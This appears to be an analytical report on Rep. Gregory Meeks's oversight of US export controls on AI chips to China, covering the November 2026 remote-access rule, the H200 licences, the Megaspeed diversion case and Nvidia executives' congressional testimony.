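The United States can't by itself keep advanced chipmaking tools from China, because Dutch and Japanese companies make some of the most important ones. In March 2025 Kessler told a closed-door meeting that he wanted BIS to engage less with two forums where governments discuss such controls, the US-EU Trade and Technology Council and the Wassenaar Arrangement. Meeks and Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, objected in a May 27 letter to Lutnick. They warned that if Washington acted alone or tried to "bully our partners", those partners would move closer to China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Democrats Probing BIS Plan to Pivot Away From Export Control Forums*.

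Meeks and Lofgren proposed small coalitions of the countries that matter most in each technology. For semiconductors, they wanted to add South Korea and Taiwan to the existing cooperation with Japan and the Netherlands. The foreign direct product rule lets BIS require licenses for some goods made abroad with American technology. Meeks and Lofgren wanted BIS to use it only "as a last resort", because foreign manufacturers might respond by redesigning their products to avoid American suppliers.

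They admitted that diplomacy had produced uneven results. Dutch, Japanese and American controls still differed in important ways, including how often each government refused licenses. Meeks and Mast showed the effect of those gaps more clearly in a letter they led on February 9, 2026 (Rep. Gregory Meeks, *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks, Chairman Mast Lead Letter*, 2026). Dutch sales to China of advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, doubled from 2022 to 2023 and doubled again in 2024, a fourfold increase while Washington was negotiating with its allies.

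Meeks, Mast and six colleagues from both parties asked the administration to press allies for countrywide bans on the tools and parts that China can't make itself. Some existing controls cover only named Chinese companies. According to the letter, these work badly because American officials need Beijing's permission to check where a machine is. Permission may take months, and Chinese security personnel must escort the officials on the visit. The signers also wanted allies to stop servicing machines already in China where possible.

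Meeks wanted the United States to be ready to act alone if allies missed "clear and reasonable deadlines", including by banning American parts in tools bound for China. This fits his earlier position that pressure on allies should be a last resort. But in May 2025 he had mainly warned about the damage pressure could do, and nine months later he was willing to set a deadline for using it. The change strengthens his position, since an ally that profits from sales to China has little reason to hurry if failed talks have no consequences.

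Mast's support also shows that both parties want to preserve China's chip shortage by denying it chipmaking tools, though they disagree about whether to relieve that shortage by selling it finished American chips.

### Renting chips instead of buying them

BIS concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export. The law firm Wiley explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that data centers abroad could therefore rent chips to customers who could not legally buy them. The House passed a bill by Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, to extend export controls to remote access, but it had not become law when the administration acted in November 2026.

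The new rule, which BIS released for inspection on November 16 and put into force three days later, regulates the export of chips instead of the rental contract. An exporter needs a license if it knows that a data center will provide more than 12 million points of total processing performance, or about 760 H200s, to companies that have their headquarters or a parent company in China or another arms-embargoed country. A Malaysian data center could rent 700 H200s to Chinese customers without crossing the threshold, but not 800, even if the operator split them between two linked sites. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centers already above the threshold have 90 days to get a license.

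The rule also requires licenses for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying companies headquartered in the United States. BIS cited a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in these countries, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The week before, Singapore had confirmed an investigation into Megaspeed, a company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

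In the same rule, BIS finally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule. The table shows how the rules for large chip orders have changed for buyers with no owners from China or other embargoed countries.

| Destination | Diffusion Rule, as planned | From May 2025 | After the November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | License and national limit | No license | No license |
| Malaysia | License and national limit | No license | License, except for qualifying US companies |
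| Saudi Arabia | License and national limit | License | License |
| UAE | License and national limit | License until July 2026, then none for approved buyers | No license for approved buyers |

The remote access threshold applies worldwide, and it should cover G42. BIS said in July that the UAE's approved buyers remain subject to the part of the regulations on forbidden uses and users, and the new control is in that part. If G42 rented more than the threshold to Chinese companies, its license-free status would not protect it. This addresses one of the concerns in Meeks's August letter, if BIS can find out who the customers are.

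BIS did not write the rule, which its own announcement credited to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council (BIS, 2026). *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* (Wang, 2026) notes that Lutnick nevertheless has wide discretion over which buyers will need extra safeguards.

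Moolenaar called the rule "an important step" the same day, in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Meeks has apparently not responded to it in public. He would presumably support its aim, though perhaps not the way Washington imposed new license requirements on five countries whose help it needs to stop smuggling. Two days after the rule's release, he joined Kamlager-Dove and Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the Judiciary Committee, in asking whether Secretary Lutnick's family finances had affected his handling of Nvidia, according to House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *Ranking Members Raskin, Meeks and Kamlager-Dove Probe Whether Lutnick’s Family Finances Shaped* (2026).

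## Meeks's demands for information from the Commerce Department and Nvidia

Meeks can't issue subpoenas from the minority, so the Commerce Department and Nvidia could ignore most of his questions. However, the Export Control Reform Act lets a ranking member obtain the Bureau of Industry and Security's licensing records on request. Meeks used that right for the H200 chip and relied mostly on ordinary letters for other matters. In December 2026, two House committees questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and its general counsel, Tim Teter.

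### The right to see licensing records

Meeks's right to information from the Commerce Department comes from 50 U.S.C. 4820(h), which requires the department to give the relevant committees any information it has obtained under the export rules "upon the request of the chairman or ranking minority member". As the ranking minority member, Meeks doesn't need a vote or the chairman's agreement. He says the right covers license applications, approvals, the conditions attached to them and the evidence behind a decision.

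For the H200, such records should show who wanted the chips, how many, and what they promised in return. They may reveal less about politics, because a White House instruction to BIS to approve an exporter's application might not count as information that the department has obtained, though the application itself plainly does.

The same provision stops members from publishing confidential records unless their committee decides that "withholding of that information is contrary to the national interest". Companies have a fair claim to this protection, since an application can reveal their customers and quantities to competitors. But it means that a ranking member, who can read the records on his own authority, needs the approval of a committee controlled by the other party to publish them.

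### The request for H200 records

On December 22, 2025, two weeks after Trump announced the H200 sales, Meeks and Elizabeth Warren sent a letter invoking the Export Control Reform Act to Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). They asked him to provide information by January 12, 2026, about the decision and to brief their committees before BIS approved any H200 license.

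Nvidia disclosed on February 25 that the administration had approved sales. In a March statement published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, Meeks and Warren said they had "finally received information" about the first license, nearly two months late.

The delay is less damning than it sounds, because ECRA sets no deadline for an answer and the two Democrats chose the January 12 date themselves. The rule that opened the way to H200 licenses took effect three days later, so BIS may not have had an approved license to hand over by then. Still, Meeks and Warren received the records only after the approval, when they could no longer influence it.

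The two said that what they read left them "more concerned than ever" about national security. They named no buyer, quantity or condition, and ECRA barred them from disclosing confidential details, so the public could not check what had alarmed them. Their reaction alone is weak evidence of a security risk, because both had opposed the sales before they saw the license.

On November 19, Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, released licensing files. They showed that the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 580,000 H200s to Chinese firms, according to Cameron (2026), in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*. The committee said the buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon has designated as Chinese military companies.

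These files support Meeks's concerns about scale and customers much better than his March statement did. The rule limits exports to half the number of chips shipped for American use, so Nvidia could export all 580,000 only after shipping 1.16 million H200s for American use. But the Pentagon's designation does not by itself forbid a company to buy chips, and approval of a sale does not mean the chips were delivered. The files also don't establish what worried Meeks and Warren about the first license, since the two never said.

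### The letter on paused measures against China

On February 23, 2026, Meeks and Sydney Kamlager-Dove wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about a Reuters report that the administration had shelved several technology security measures before an April meeting between Trump and China's president. The measures included restrictions on U.S. sales by the router maker TP-Link, the telecom companies China Mobile and China Unicom, and makers of Chinese electric trucks. Meeks's office published the letter's text in *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks, Kamlager-Dove Demand Secretary Lutnick Provide Answers* (2026).

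Meeks saw in this the same pattern of giving up security measures to calm a trade dispute, though none of it directly concerned chip exports. He and Kamlager-Dove asked which measures the department had paused, who had ordered the pauses and how long they would last. They also asked whether BIS's leaders had told staff to ignore China and focus on other countries, and whether anyone had assessed the security consequences. They wanted written answers by March 6.

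The last request was probably the most useful, because a government can reasonably delay a measure for diplomatic reasons but should know what harm the delay does. There is no public record of a reply. Meeks also had less legal leverage than with the H200, because restrictions on what Chinese companies sell in the United States are not export controls, and ECRA's right to information doesn't clearly cover them.

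### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a cloud computing company in Singapore, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. American officials suspect that it diverted restricted chips to China. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, and according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026), no charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia had been reported as of November 11.

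The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, according to a joint statement with the Department of Justice (2026). In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The next month, BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in the criminal investigation. Commerce paused its own inquiry at the Justice Department's request, EconoTimes reported.

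Pausing an administrative inquiry for prosecutors, though not suspicious in itself, doesn't fully explain why BIS left Megaspeed off the Entity List, because BIS can list a company without waiting for criminal charges. The need to keep the investigation secret would not be a convincing reason either, since Megaspeed had known about it at least since the inspection.

Until November 2026, Megaspeed could generally have rented computing power to Chinese customers lawfully, using chips that stayed in Southeast Asia, so the value of its purchases shouldn't be treated as the value of smuggled chips. To establish a violation, investigators would have to show that it moved chips to China or broke another rule, such as the ban on military uses.

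### Letters to Cantor Fitzgerald and Trump

Meeks, Kamlager-Dove and Jamie Raskin raised Megaspeed in a November 17 letter to Brandon Lutnick (House Judiciary Committee Democrats, 2026). Lutnick is the commerce secretary's son and the chairman of Cantor Fitzgerald, an investment firm that his father ran until joining the government. The lawmakers asked whether the firm's interests had influenced the secretary's decisions on export controls, including a reported refusal to put Megaspeed on the Entity List.

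They requested Cantor's documents and communications about possible changes to chip controls, suspected diversion to China and an alleged Chinese intelligence operation aimed at Jensen Huang. The request had a December 1 deadline and included messages to clients, which could show whether Cantor had traded on inside information about policy or passed it along.

The three Democrats had some grounds for asking. Howard Lutnick had transferred his stake in Cantor to trusts for his adult children, so his family still stood to gain from its investments. The Democrats wrote, citing press reports, that Cantor cut its Nvidia holding by about 49% between September 2025 and March 2026, while officials were looking into the alleged intelligence operation. They also cited a CNN report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others had identified Lutnick as the main obstacle to listing Megaspeed.

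Their financial argument has problems. They wrote that Cantor held more than 3.5 million Nvidia shares, worth over $1.3 billion, when Lutnick took office. At Nvidia's price then of about $140, 3.5 million shares would have been worth about $490 million. They also claimed that Lutnick's obstruction had propped up Nvidia's share price for months. Losing Megaspeed as a customer would probably have lowered the price only slightly, because its purchases were small compared with Nvidia's annual revenue of more than $200 billion. News that Chinese intelligence might have targeted the company's chief executive could have lowered it much more. None of this shows that Lutnick acted to help Cantor or told the firm anything.

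CBS News reported that Lutnick had blocked scrutiny of companies suspected of funneling chips to China, a claim he dismissed as "fake news" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang reveals details of Trump relationship in closed-door testimony*). The joint statement credited the Megaspeed investigation to the Commerce Department's work under Lutnick. He is due to testify before the Senate Banking Committee on December 17.

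Meeks wrote to Trump on November 24 with Raskin and the senior Democrats on two other committees.

The four Democrats asked when Trump had first learned of the suspicions, who had told him and what he had done to limit the risk, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *House Democrats Demand Answers from Trump on NVIDIA* (2026). They also asked for all communications between senior officials and Nvidia's board in the eleven days between Huang's resignation and reinstatement. Trump had at first denied hearing of the risks in May, then said they "could have been mentioned".

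Neither Trump nor Cantor appears to have answered the letters publicly. The White House did confirm to Newsweek that Trump played a part in the reinstatement, and the magazine quoted the White House communications director, Steven Cheung, as saying, "We have to protect our geniuses." Newsweek also quoted a Justice Department official, who said investigators had found nothing to show that Huang or Nvidia broke the law.

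Trump also said the administration had investigated thoroughly and cleared Huang before he intervened. According to Meeks, Huang testified that nobody from the administration ever contacted him or Nvidia's staff. That can't be true of every inquiry, because Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records about Megaspeed in May 2025. If Huang meant the review that supposedly cleared him, his testimony is a good reason to doubt that it was thorough.

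### What Huang said about diversion

Huang answered questions under oath for nearly 12 hours on December 1, in a transcribed interview with the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the House Select Committee on China. The Republicans who led both committees were also critical of him. By their count, he said "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times. He could not say how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, how much it had earned from them or why it had stopped selling.

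The House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats published *Meeks Issues Statement on Transcribed Interview with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) that day. In it, Meeks said Huang had now accepted under oath that "some NVIDIA chips had been diverted to China". In 2025, Huang had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion".

In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), Republicans wrote that Huang said he had seen reports of chip smuggling and did not deny that it had happened, but would not say whether he stood by his earlier remarks. They went further after the committees released the 253-page transcript on December 4. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026), they cited pages 14 to 16 and wrote that Huang admitted,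 after repeated questions, that there was evidence of smuggling.

Meeks was right that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had changed his position, but Meeks's wording goes somewhat further than the Republican accounts. Accepting that there is evidence of smuggling is not quite the same as agreeing that particular chips reached China. The admission adds little to what was already known about smuggling, since a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in October 2025. It matters mainly because Huang can no longer easily use a blanket denial to argue against tighter controls.

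Huang replied to the committees that Nvidia had strong procedures for following export rules. In a statement prepared for a Senate hearing two days later, he said Nvidia had not knowingly sold advanced chips to companies that diverted them to China, according to CBS News' *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). This is compatible with the admission, since buyers can deceive a seller. Whether Nvidia ignored warning signs depends on the Megaspeed sales records, whose details Huang could not recall.

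Meeks also asked whether Alice Huang had influenced what Jensen Huang told the government about export controls. Jensen Huang answered "Absolutely not, sir" when asked whether she had requested that he oppose tighter restrictions or lobby Trump for H200 or Blackwell sales. He acknowledged direct contact with senior Chinese officials but said they had not made such requests either.

### The ballroom donation

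Meeks said the administration had solicited a donation from Nvidia for Trump's new White House ballroom, and that Nvidia had given the money shortly before it won permission to sell the H200. Huang's testimony supports both points. He said someone from the White House had contacted a member of his team and "presented options of what other people have done". In October 2025, about two months before Trump approved the sales, Nvidia's board chose the highest option, $25 million.

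Huang testified that Trump had not made the request himself and that, as far as he knew, Lutnick hadn't either. Novaknown's *Nvidia Paid $25M for Trump's Ballroom* (2026) reported that Meeks had said Trump personally solicited the gift, a claim Huang's testimony contradicts. In his written statement, Meeks mentioned only "the administration". Even that may be slightly inaccurate, because an unnamed source told NBC News that the caller was Meredith O'Rourke, a Trump fundraiser who works outside the government. But the White House had listed her as the main contact on its donation form, so Nvidia had good reason to treat her request as official.

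The timing is fair grounds for suspicion, but it doesn't prove that the donation was made in exchange for the H200 decision. Huang said there was "no relationship" between the two, and an Nvidia spokesman said the company's support for the country was "independent of any business interests". A spokesperson for Trump and O'Rourke said the president "can't be bought."

Nvidia was one of many donors. A leaked list showed 67 donations totaling $333 million. Nvidia's gift was about five times the average, and Apple gave at the same level. Companies without a pending chip license also gave generously, though many large companies want something from the government.

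Huang's account of the revenue share is more useful to Meeks, because it describes bargaining over the sales themselves. Huang said Trump first asked for 50% of the proceeds from H200 sales to China. Huang proposed 15%, and Trump decided on 25%. By this account, Trump negotiated the revenue share directly with the company that wanted permission to sell, though this doesn't show that he approved the sales for the money. After the transcript came out, Meeks said the testimony showed how far the administration had "put U.S. national security up for sale".

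### The White House guidance and the deleted messages

Meeks was also right that the White House had sent guidance before the interview. Huang's lawyer, Joshua Levy, told the committees that he had received an email from the White House Counsel's Office but "no instruction" to withhold information. Politico reported that the office used the email to ask for "thoughtful consideration" of how public disclosure could affect foreign policy or national security.

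Meeks called this "a thinly veiled attempt to limit Mr. Huang's ability to testify freely". That is possible, since Nvidia depends on the administration for export licenses and Huang would have noticed even a polite warning. But the White House also confirmed that it didn't plan to assert executive privilege, a president's claim to keep certain communications confidential. Privilege would have been the more obvious way to stop Huang from discussing his talks with Trump. There isn't enough evidence to attribute Huang's many memory lapses to the email. The White House does not seem to have answered Meeks's criticism directly.

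Huang's deleted messages may be a more serious obstacle for Meeks. Huang said he removed messages "on a routine basis" and could not recall whether he had deleted any exchanged with Trump or Lutnick. Meeks said the deleted texts "likely" included some with the president. That inference is reasonable, though Huang testified that he and Trump rarely texted and usually spoke by phone. According to Meeks, Huang promised to preserve his messages from now on, but that won't recover any he deleted from the months when Trump was deciding on the H20 and H200.

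### Teter's testimony

Teter testified on December 2 that he had told Nvidia to block sales to Megaspeed in October 2025, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026). However, the Commerce and Justice Departments said in their joint statement that Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June. Both accounts could be true if the June measure was incomplete, but any Nvidia chips that Megaspeed received between June and October would then need explaining. Teter also indicated that Nvidia may not have told the manufacturers that distribute its products in Southeast Asia about its later block on businesses in Alice Huang's network.

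His testimony also bears on whether Nvidia's contacts with Commerce officials had affected the diversion investigation, a question Democrats were examining, as Outlook India (2026) reported in November. Teter said he had raised Megaspeed with Kessler, who referred him to BIS's enforcement officials. They declined to discuss the case, telling him it would be "highly unusual" to share information about an ongoing investigation. Their refusal, as he described it, is some evidence against improper influence. But Teter also said that one "must consider the possibility" that Huang had wanted him to approach the government as a favor to Alice Huang.

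Teter's testimony about the H200 was the most important to Meeks's dispute with BIS. He said that around early 2026, Kessler sent him proposed national security conditions for selling the chip to China. Teter shared them with Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, and combined their edits into a common position. At Kessler's request, he then presented that position on a call with several American agencies.

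The Chinese buyers were commenting on safeguards meant to restrain them, while BIS had not invited the American public to comment on the January rule. Officials do often ask companies whether proposed conditions are workable, and buyers may know about practical problems officials have missed. The drafts and edits would show whether the Chinese companies corrected technical details or weakened the protections.

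Teter also confirmed that Chinese companies had asked Nvidia to use two intermediaries, Maginfra and New Matrix, for H200 sales. When the committees raised reports that these firms might be fronts for smuggling, he questioned whether preventing diversion within China mattered. But the administration's own ban on military users has little effect if a buyer can pass its chips to anyone else in China.
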